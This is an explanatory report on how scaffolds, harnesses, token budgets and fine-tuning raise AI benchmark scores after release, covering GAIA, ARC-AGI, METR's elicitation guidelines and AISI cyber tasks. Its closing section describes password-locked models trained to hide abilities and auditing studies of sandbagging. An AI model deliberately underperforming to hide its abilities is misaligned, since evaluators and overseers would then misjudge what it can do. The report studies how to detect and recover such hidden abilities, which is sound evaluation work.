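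Other models scored differently with different scaffolds, even when the tools were the same. On Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with the plan-first design and 75.2% with the planner-actor-rater design. On Level 1, Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, scored 22.6% with the plan-first design, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. The plan was to leave it on, but in a pilot the cost varied unpredictably between providers. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may replace some of the reasoning the model would otherwise do, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning on, as people normally use these models.

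### Rules and code from a stronger model

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026) tested scaffolds that a strong model, the builder, wrote for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The builder received 195 questions with answers and wrote a scaffold, which the researchers ran on the full set of 3,900 questions from four benchmarks. A typical question might ask where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while the character was away.

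Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 on average across the four benchmarks. With one, it averaged 0.763 over 57 runs, and every run beat the starting score. With scaffolds written by GPT-5.5, it averaged 0.875, and its best run scored 0.912. The average was 0.855 when GPT-5.5 worked in Cursor, a code editor. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a scaffold, so adding a scaffold often raised the score more than switching to the larger model did. GPT-5.4-mini could also raise its own score by about 0.17 to 0.22 with scaffolds it wrote itself.

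But the best scaffolds left little for GPT-5.4-mini to do. In the run that scored 0.912, ordinary code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without it. In another run, Opus 4.7 wrote a program that answered every question without GPT-5.4-mini and scored 0.879. That score shows only how well Opus 4.7 can program a solution to these benchmarks. If elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, a scaffold that replaces the model isn't elicitation, even though the result could appear on a leaderboard under the model's name.

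The starting score was also suspiciously low. Two of the four benchmarks have two possible answers per question, so guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.503 on one and 0.412 on the other. Every scaffold made the model answer in a fixed format, and most added rules for questions that ask for the least likely option. Some of the gain probably came from fixing a bare prompt that a careful tester wouldn't have used.

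### What the model keeps between moves

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions, and small inefficiencies cost a lot of points. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, from a news site on AI, explains the scoring. For each level that the agent completes, the score is:

(human moves / agent's moves)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs twice as many moves scores 25%. An agent that completed every level with 26% more moves than the human would score about 63%, so a 63% score doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed a third of the games.

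ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the older part of a long record instead of dropping it (compaction). The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 60 points.

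| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |

The higher-scoring runs also cost less, because an agent that finds the solution in fewer moves uses fewer tokens. TNW also reported that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning set to none. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so the fuller record of past moves probably accounts for most of the gain. Nobody has published runs that confirm this by switching on each feature separately for Astra.

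Testers disagree about whether using the adapter is fair. ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to treat all developers' models alike. But ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and the cost. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. The adapter meets his criteria, because TNW found that it relies on documented features open to any developer.

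OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two kinds of change. The Decoder compares the 38.3% with Sol's official score of 7.8%, which makes the gain look larger. The 25-point gain on the public games is the better estimate, although it comes from OpenAI's own runs.

In August 2026, NVIDIA reported a still larger difference, using a more elaborate agent but weaker controls. Claude Opus 5 cleared all 183 levels of the 25 public games inside an agent called AVO, for a score of 100, whereas ARC Prize had measured about 30%. AVO keeps a permanent memory of earlier attempts, and a supervisor redirects it when it stops making progress. NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure what AVO contributed, because the reasoning setting, the agent and the test procedure all changed at once. Its result also comes from public games, which designers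 can study, rather than ARC Prize's semi-private set. VISTA, a separate harness, had already cleared the same 183 levels with Opus 5, in 7,542 moves to AVO's 6,624. Given these two independent successes, Opus 5 can probably solve the public games in a suitable agent.

The strongest models now score so close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 that it can measure little further gain of this kind. ARC Prize's results table, with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and has no column for the harness, so a judge can't tell from it how much of the rise since Astra's 62.7% came from better models. Smaller models in the table, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, still have plenty of room to improve.

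### The effects side by side

Comparing gains in percentage points can mislead, since a model that starts at 76% can gain at most 24 points. The last column of the table therefore divides each gain by the distance between the starting score and 100%.

| Test and model | What changed | Scores | Gain in points | Share of the remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 agent tasks, GPT-4 | OpenAI's post-training | 5% to 30% | 26 | 27% |
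| 195 agent tasks, GPT-4 | Better scaffold | 30% to 38% | 8, not significant | 11% |
| Time horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct to Claude Code | No significant difference | – | – |
| Time horizon, GPT-5 | Triframe to Codex | No significant difference | – | – |
| GAIA Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 | ReAct to planner-actor-rater, with other tools | 56% to 84% | 28 (14 if faulty runs count as wrong) | 64% |
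| GAIA Level 2, GPT-5.5 | ReAct to plan-first, with other tools | About 76% to 82% | 6 | 25% |
| Questions about beliefs and intentions, GPT-5.4-mini | No scaffold to the best builder's scaffolds | 48.8% to 87.5% | 39 | 76% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning and older moves retained | 13.3% to 38.3% | 25 | 29% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard harness to Provider Adapter | 62.7% to 98.6% | 36 | 96% |

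These comparisons differ in model, task and starting point at once, so we can't tell from them which factor matters most, but we can rule out some simple answers.

### Why the effects differ

One explanation is that developers have already done most of the elicitation. In 2024, METR tentatively concluded that outsiders would struggle to add much to a model that its developer had competently trained to act as an agent. The results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 two years later fit that view. Astra's results don't, because changing the harness moved its score by 36 points or more even though OpenAI had trained it far more heavily than GPT-4.

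Both findings make sense if post-training limits how much a good scaffold can add but doesn't protect a model from a setup that takes something away. ReAct and Triframe gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 the tools and tokens they needed. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 removed most of the record of Astra's own play, and the GAIA test switched off the reasoning that developers had trained into their models. If this explanation is right, heavy training may even make a model depend more on the particular features it was trained with.

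The gain from better elicitation may also depend on how far the starting score is below the maximum, which *AI4AI at Test-Time* tested directly. Five builders wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a much higher starting score of 0.761. GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.262 and Gemini gained 0.110, which is 51% and 46% of the room each had left. Across individual benchmarks, the correlation between room and gain was 0.75. Gemini's score fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where it had already been doing well.

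*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* partly supports its author's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On Level 1, with the faulty runs removed, the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But Opus already scored 83% on Level 1 with plain ReAct, counting every run, so it had less room to improve there than on the harder Level 2. On Level 2, the pattern disappeared and Opus had the largest gap of the three models.

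The gap between a model's starting score and the maximum only sets an upper limit on the gain from better elicitation. GPT-4 started 70 points below the maximum on the 195 agent tasks, and better scaffolds raised its score by 8 points. A low starting score may mean that the setup is limiting the model, or that the tasks are too hard for it.

How much elicitation helps also depends on the kind of task, though the effect is hard to predict. Scaffolds that replaced GPT-5.4-mini with code did best on questions that follow a regular pattern. Code answered about 94% of the questions on average on the most regular of the four benchmarks, compared with about 36% on the one with the most free-form dialogue. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules from its own earlier moves, so memory is unusually valuable.

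Even experts can be wrong about where better elicitation will help. The GAIA study predicted beforehand that the plan-first design would help most on questions with attached documents, because reading files seems to benefit from planning. The data supported this in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that result disappeared when the faulty runs were removed. The test was weak because there were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

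Scaffolds tuned to a test can produce large gains that don't carry over. The Decoder reports an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini did work on new questions from the same four benchmarks. Their scores on the full set averaged only about 0.02 below their best scores on the 195 sample questions. The study didn't test them on other benchmarks.

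But tuning can't explain all of these results. The Provider Adapter uses general features and still raised Astra's score by 36 points or more. On the 195 agent tasks, which the engineers had held out from development, better scaffolds raised scores by only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The time-horizon comparison showed no significant difference either, even though developers had optimised the commercial scaffolds for their own models.

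The quality of the starting setup fits the evidence better than any of these. In each comparison where a scaffold raised the score by 25 points or more, the weaker setup lacked an ordinary feature: a record of past moves, a text editor, reasoning mode, or a prompt that got usable answers. When the starting setup had a working loop, suitable tools and enough tokens, more elaborate scaffolds added little that the tests could detect. The 29-point difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also reflect a weak starting setup, since the simple scaffold stopped after 50 messages while Anthropic's let some attempts run past 100 turns.

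A forecaster estimating how far a release score might rise can therefore learn more from what the testers left out than from how sophisticated later scaffolds might become. Some omissions, such as a low token limit or a disabled reasoning mode, are easy to spot in advance. The effect of others, such as the loss of Sol's reasoning between moves, becomes clear only when someone fixes them.

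## How long gains continue after release

Better setups can move a score a long way, but a forecaster also needs to know when the improvements arrive. To see this, take one checkpoint and plot its best published score against the months since its release. If sᵢ is the i-th valid result that anyone publishes for the model, and tᵢ is the number of months from release to publication, the height of the curve at month t is:

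B(t) = the largest sᵢ for which tᵢ ≤ t

The curve of a model's best score over time starts at the release score, stays flat until somebody beats it, jumps, and goes flat again. Its shape depends on how far the score is below the model's capability ceiling and on how much effort people still put into that model.

A hypothetical example shows how much the duration of gains depends on effort. Suppose teams publish ten attempts a month with one model, and each attempt is an independent draw from the same range of possible scores. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best, so attempt n sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.9 after ten attempts and 5.2 after a hundred. That means about three records in the first month and two more over the next nine months. If most teams lose interest after the first month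 and publish only one attempt a month between them, those two later records take seven and a half years.

Real attempts aren't independent, because teams copy and improve on each other's methods, which produces more records than independent attempts would. But even with independent attempts, long stretches without a new record are normal, and one doesn't show that the model has reached its limit.

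### Dated cases

Several well-documented cases come from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the older tests in the ARC Prize series. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet as saying it scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. In June 2024, Greenblatt reported 50% on the public test set in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and chose among them by checking their output on the worked examples. He also wrote prompts with careful step-by-step reasoning, showed the model each puzzle as both images and text, and had it revise some of its programs. The work took about six days, according to the copy of his post on the blog of his employer, Redwood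 Research. ARC Prize gives his system a score of 43%, with 2,048 programs per puzzle. The gain was at least 38 points within about a month, though this is approximate because the 5% may come from a different set of puzzles.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in a similar way. ARC Prize (2025) verified that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, scored 31% by itself at $0.81 per puzzle. With a refinement loop from the company Poetiq, it scored 54% at about $31 per puzzle. The loop checks each solution the model proposes and uses the result to improve the next one. Poetiq reported a similar score for Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice the cost.

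*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers, eight from a text version of the puzzle, ten from an image and eleven from models writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates, and each picks the best two. The system submits the two answers that get the most points from these picks, since the rules allow two guesses. Land found that on the hardest puzzles most candidates often shared the same wrong answer. On the public puzzles, the judges got seven more test grids right than a majority vote would have.

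The candidates come from three companies' models, so the 72.9% can't be credited to any one of those models. But GPT-5.2 wrote 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging, and it scored 52.9% by itself at $1.90 per puzzle. Land's system scored 20 points higher at about 20 times the cost. His abstract lists 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro working alone, but his table lists that result under Poetiq's system.

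| Model and test | Release | Model alone | Later score | When | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | March 2023 | 67% | 94% | October 2023 | LATS scaffold |
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | May 2024 | 5% | 43% to 50% | June 2024 | Thousands of programs per puzzle |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | 31% | 54% | By the end of 2025 | Poetiq's refinement loop |
| GPT-5.2 with two other models, ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | 52.9% | 72.9% | Submitted December 2025, announced February 2026 | Up to 29 candidates and three judges |

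In three of the four cases, the gain came within weeks of release. One reason is that people often have a method ready before the model exists. Land worked on his design for several months in the autumn of 2025, using earlier models, and switched to GPT-5.2 the month it came out. The gain for GPT-4 took seven months because its method was new. A forecaster might expect an early jump when people apply existing methods to a new model, and perhaps smaller, less predictable ones as new methods appear. Four successes can't establish this pattern, because people rarely write up the months in which a score stayed the same.

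The date of a gain is also uncertain. Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result 50 days later, on 3 February 2026. A question about the best published score at the end of 2025 would not have counted this result, even though the system already worked.

### Gains that need only a bigger budget

A fixed model's score can rise without any new method when it spends more tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, gave models much higher token limits than usual on cybersecurity tasks. Models needed the increase from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks. At the higher limit, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

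At those prices, any serious tester could have found the extra successes soon after release. Testers limit what they spend on each attempt because they need several attempts at each of many tasks, which raises the total cost. Sometimes they also limit attempts for reasons other than cost. AISI caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons, because without the cap models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that, with this cap and its simple scaffold, its results understate what the models can do.

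Low token caps greatly understate capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

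On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points. AISI's illustrative example is a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5 points per doubling. If the price of running the model halved every year and a user kept spending the same amount, the score would rise by about 5 points a year without any new technique.

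This effect is probably weaker in practice for a single fixed model, because its developer sets the price and may not lower it. When the price of a given level of capability falls, the cause is often a newer, cheaper model. Users then switch to the new model instead of buying longer runs with the old one.

The effect also depends on the model's age and the task. AISI found that a larger budget rarely changed cybersecurity results until about November 2025, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. In a separate AISI study of simulated network attacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

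Gains on software tasks seem to level off sooner. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no further gain on one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, beyond 16 million. These findings are compatible because they cover different budget ranges. A forecaster should expect a later gain if the release test stopped at 1 million tokens, but little gain from budget alone if it stopped at 16 million.

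### Two reasons for a flat curve

A model's best score can stop rising because the model is near the limit of what it can do or because people have moved on to the next model, and a plot of the scores looks the same in both cases.

GPT-4o's result on ARC-AGI-1 shows how hard it is to tell how long gains continue after release. Berman, the next leader on the public ranking, writes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that he had read Greenblatt's post and wondered how much further the idea could go. He used Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than GPT-4o, so his success doesn't show whether his improvements would have raised GPT-4o's score. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and people trying to set a record had little reason to return to GPT-4o.

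Attention moved on even faster with ARC-AGI-2. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) came out a week after ARC Prize announced Land's result. It lists Claude Opus 4.6 alone at 79.0% on the public puzzles, at $3.81 per puzzle. Land's system had scored 76.1% on the same puzzles at $19.69 each. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 alone scored 90.4% on the semi-private puzzles in July 2026. Land had predicted that his method would raise the scores of stronger models too, but that its lead over the best single model would shrink.

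One way to separate the two explanations is to test the older model with a newer method. Symbolica did this with its own software, Agentica, which lets a model write and run Python in a persistent session and delegate parts of the task to copies of itself. Although Opus 4.6 was already available, Symbolica also ran Agentica on Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The older model's score on the public puzzles rose from 28.2% to 49.6%, so its earlier score was well below what it could achieve.

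Symbolica sells the approach it is testing, and its baselines need careful reading. Its baseline for Opus 4.5 allowed half as much reasoning as ARC Prize did when it measured 37.6% on the semi-private puzzles, so some of the 21-point gain may come from longer reasoning rather than from Agentica. For GPT-5.2, Symbolica reports a baseline of 59.8% on 107 puzzles, or 53.3% on all 120. Both figures match 64 solved puzzles, so the lower one appears to count the 13 puzzles without a result as failures. The true baseline could be anywhere from 53% to 64%, which would make the gain to Agentica's 70.3% between 6 and 17 points.

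Agentica raised Opus 4.5's score by 21 points and Opus 4.6's by only 6, but in both cases it closed about 30% of the gap to 100%. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that scaffolds had stopped helping the newer model.

A second check is whether the score was still rising when the tester stopped. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope at the end of each curve:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

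The slope of a model's score curve gives the points it would gain from a tenfold larger token budget if the slope stayed the same. A gain below 1 point counts as weak growth. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, all six models had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. If the cybersecurity score of one of those ten models now stays flat for a year, that is probably because nobody paid for longer runs. On HealthBench, a longer run of the same kind probably wouldn't help, though a different scaffold still might.

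A model's score can level off because the model can't do the rest of the task or because little of the task is left. On AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both stopped improving within the tested budget. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, lacked the ability to go further. Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

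### Old models stay in use, but few gains get recorded

Old models still get some attention. For their audit of academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to identify from each abstract which models the paper had tested. They ranked those models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most common main model in these papers from early 2024 until the third quarter of 2025. When a paper tested several models, the audit counted the most capable one. GPT-4o then replaced GPT-4 and was still the most common in the first quarter of 2026, almost two years after its release. The median paper's model was 10.45 index points behind the best model available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is about 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same index. The median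 paper's gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of this lag is uncertain, because fewer than one in five full texts gave the date of the tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a usable date and had a ranked model, the median distance was only 3.5 points, but papers that record their dates may be more careful in other ways too, so they may not represent the rest. The median paper was still behind the frontier under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

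These studies keep using old models but do little to raise their scores. A medical researcher usually wants to know how well a familiar product handles a set of cases, not how high it could score. Even if such a study did obtain a record score, others often could not use it, because few papers fully report their settings. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied, though the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Among full texts that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to them.

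Many papers identified the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", with no version, so their high scores can't be placed on any particular model's curve. A flat curve may therefore also mean that better results exist but lack the details a judge would need. How often this happens can't be determined from the audit, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests.

### The dispute over unused ability

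Researchers disagree about how much ability remains unused in released models. Those who think much remains argue that people found many of GPT-3's uses long after its release, and that developers today spend far more effort on their next model than on getting everything out of the last one. They also cite the money companies make from scaffolds such as Cursor and Claude Code as a sign that models have valuable abilities that go unused without such tools. They add that a critic's failure to name the next useful method is weak evidence against further gains, because few people could have named today's methods three years ago.

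Sceptics reply that well-equipped testers have looked for further gains and found little. METR's scaffolds improved GPT-4 far less than OpenAI's post-training had, and METR later found no significant advantage for commercial scaffolds. People may pay for a commercial scaffold because it makes a model pleasant to work with, not because it helps the model solve harder problems. Sceptics also point out that the developer's next round of post-training, six months later, has often added more than outsiders could in that time.

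The post-training results support both sides. If post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has, as Interconnects argues, the success of reasoning models suggests that earlier models had a lot of unused potential. But a customer who can only send prompts can't reach that potential. Later gains should therefore be smaller for a prediction that allows only prompts, tools and scaffolds than for one that allows heavy fine-tuning, and some of the disagreement comes from people assuming different limits.

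The gain from better elicitation can be measured in months of model progress. On ARC-AGI-2, it was worth about two months, since Land's system used models available in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 alone outscored it on the public puzzles in February 2026. For GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1, the gain was worth at most about six months, the time until o3's result.

The figure is larger for cybersecurity. AISI had estimated that time horizons on its tasks doubled every 4.7 months when models had a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Raising the budget to 50 million increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, which is 2.8 doublings, or roughly 13 months of progress at that rate. So someone willing to use 20 times as many tokens could get from a released model what others would get with the smaller budget about a year later. That gain is substantial, but the extra tokens cost money, and the next generation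 of models can use larger budgets too.

ARC Prize expects developers to build general refinement methods into their own products, so customers won't need to write a scaffold. Gains found after one model's release would then be included in the next model's release score, and outsiders would have less time in which it made sense to work on the older model. Some gains may be missed when they stop, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

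On programming, the evidence favours sceptics, who doubt that released models have much unused ability. Developers train their models heavily on programming and can check the answers automatically. The case for unused ability is stronger on messier work, such as running a small shop or operating a computer through its screen, where developers have probably put in much less effort. Agents doing this work still make mistakes that better tools and instructions might prevent. If so, scores on these tasks could keep rising for longer after release, but testers have fewer reliable benchmarks for measuring the improvement.

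## Estimating what a model could do before anyone has shown it

If testers could estimate a model's capability ceiling at release, forecasters wouldn't have to wait months to see how far its score rises. Testers can try to estimate it by improving the setup until they run out of good ideas, fine-tuning the model, or checking what others have achieved with similar models.

### METR's guidelines and the safety margin

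METR (2024) wrote guidelines for testers who want to know what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without doing all of that work themselves. The tester splits the tasks into a development set, for improving the agent, and a test set, for scoring it afterwards. Without this split, a high score might only show that the scaffold suited those particular tasks. The procedure has five steps:

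1. Fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available.
2. Run the agent on the development set, read the failures and sort them by how easily someone could fix them.
3. Fix what can be fixed and repeat. Stop once the easy fixes are done and either every major type of failure has had attention or the five biggest have and new types are appearing.
4. Run the agent on the test set and correct only the failures that the rules allow.
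5. Add a safety margin for improvements that other people may find later.

The result depends heavily on how the tester sorts the failures.

| Type of failure | Example | What the tester does on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix would work on nearly any task | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
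| Trade-off: a fix for one task may harm others | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens | Fix it, or work on it in the development set and leave what remains |

GPT-5's habit of ending a Codex run by offering to do more would count as a spurious failure, since METR's list includes agents that wait for a reply from a user who isn't there. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case because METR lists the loss of important information from an agent's earlier record as a trade-off. A tester who had tried to fix that problem on the development set could therefore leave its effect in the final score, which could have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points or more.

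Correcting failures can also push a score too high. A tester might count a run as a success because one easily fixed mistake ended it, even though the agent might still have failed at a later step. METR worries more about the opposite error, because a developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it says testers shouldn't use their discretion over reruns to lower the total.

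The safety margin covers what the tester didn't have time to find. In the example protocol that METR (2024) published with the guidelines, tasks fall into seven levels, from a few minutes of human work to between 64 and 256 hours. Each level covers tasks about four times as long as the level below. The tester averages the agent's success rate at each level, adds the seven averages to get L, and converts the sum into a horizon in hours:

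H = 4^L / 60

This calculation is older than the curve that Kwa and colleagues fit to get a time horizon. One of METR's example agents succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two, which gives it an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

Because L is an exponent, modest improvements can lengthen the horizon considerably. METR's scaffolds raised GPT-4's success rate by 8 points. If later work added 8 points at each of the four levels from 15 minutes to 64 hours, the example agent's horizon would rise to 2.7 hours. A gain of 16 points, roughly the largest consistent with METR's GPT-4 data, would raise it to about 4 hours.

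This is only an illustration, because METR didn't measure its gains on this scale. METR ran the GPT-4 experiments to get a rough idea of how large the margin should be, and left the conversion into hours for later work. It also warned that its tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities. Developers may have done less to improve these abilities in their models, which would leave more room for later gains.

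At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically and that their margin is large enough. METR doesn't ask them to rule out that another team might find a large gain within a week by trying 100 strategies. A careful tester could have made this declaration about GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before LATS raised the model's HumanEval score.

METR suggests checking the declaration later, either by having another team try to beat the score or by having the testers compare their projection with what agents achieve. The second check would treat each safety margin as a forecast and give testers a track record.

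The guidelines themselves lack such a record. When METR published them, it called them "reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed that the types of failure behave as expected. In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that an experienced small team could do the work within a month, but says that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of labour.

METR is more confident about models far below the level that worries it. If a model's horizon is under one hour, METR considers a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely, even if the developer scales the model up fourfold. A forecaster can use the same reasoning when a release score is far below the number in the question, but GPT-4o's jump on ARC-AGI-1 within about a month showed that a large gap isn't always enough to rule that number out.

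Better records would help testers choose a margin. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a small pilot, keep test answers out of the development work and report failed attempts. A margin calculated only from published successes would probably be too large.

### Testing the method on a hidden ability

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model and its score stays at 30%. The model may have reached its ceiling, or the fine-tuning may have failed. To find out which, the tester needs to try the same method on a model with a previously measured ability that an ordinary test misses.

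Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made password-locked models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, even if nobody knows that prompt. The prompt can't supply the ability itself, so asking for a professional translation is reasonable but pasting in a French-English dictionary isn't.

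They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and poor answers when it didn't. The poor answers came from a weaker model, which in most experiments had about 1 billion parameters. The training data combined two sets, where x is a problem:

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

Researchers know the model's score with the password, so they can try to reach that score without the password and see how close they get.

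Fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that need a long answer, such as writing code or solving maths problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, this took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns much less from a one-letter answer. Fine-tuning on solutions to one category of maths problem also unlocked the other categories, even when each category had its own password.

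Recovery depended on the quality of the examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models on solutions from Llama 7B, another small model, the models scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below what they scored with the password. More of these solutions didn't close the gap. They say this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on examples written by an earlier Claude. The problem is worst for abilities that no available teacher has, and many capability forecasts are about those abilities.

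If testers can grade answers but have no good examples, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, researchers had the model write 640 solutions, fine-tuned it on 64 of the best, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code. It worked badly on maths when the model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model, because that model was so weak at maths that there were too few correct solutions to learn from.

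A later experiment used larger models and did not tell the testers which ones were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models and another examine them. Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, hid abilities behind a password. Both came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Prompting didn't reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning on one worked solution did. The testers trained each model many times on a transcript of a Claude model solving a task. Cedar then scored above its password score on every task. Oak hid its ability only on a set of hacking puzzles, and the testers ran out of time before applying the method to tasks that need tools. When the researchers tried it after the experiment, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

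Other kinds of training did less well. Training Cedar on one task usually raised its scores on others, but this barely helped Oak's hacking score. Training the models not to refuse requests lowered scores on most tasks. Taylor and colleagues note that training against refusals had worked in earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), but that those studies often used training material much closer to the test. So a method that passes a check on one hidden ability can still fail on another.

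Fine-tuning can also raise a model above its password score. In Oak, the password revealed only 13 points of hidden ability, while fine-tuning added 35. Some of the gap may exist only because the testers tried several lengths of training and kept the one that scored highest on the test itself. Some may be new learning, since models that hid nothing also improved, in one case by 10 points on hard science questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one example, because the opponent always played the same way and the example showed a winning sequence.

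*Excess Description Length* offers a way to separate bringing out an old ability from teaching a new one. The full title of the paper is *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), and it measures how much information training adds to a model's weights. In simplified form:

EDL = (bits needed to encode the examples while the model is still learning from them) − (bits needed with the finished model)

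A large rise in score for few bits would suggest that the model already had most of the ability. The paper uses toy models to show when this inference is valid. If a question allows fine-tuning up to a stated cost, it doesn't matter whether the model already had the ability or gained it from the fine-tuning.

Password experiments can also measure a method's missed-detection rate, but that would take many more models than the ten Taylor and colleagues built, and they say they can't give numerical guarantees. METR suggests, but doesn't require, running a whole evaluation on a password-locked model to check that the lock doesn't change the final score.

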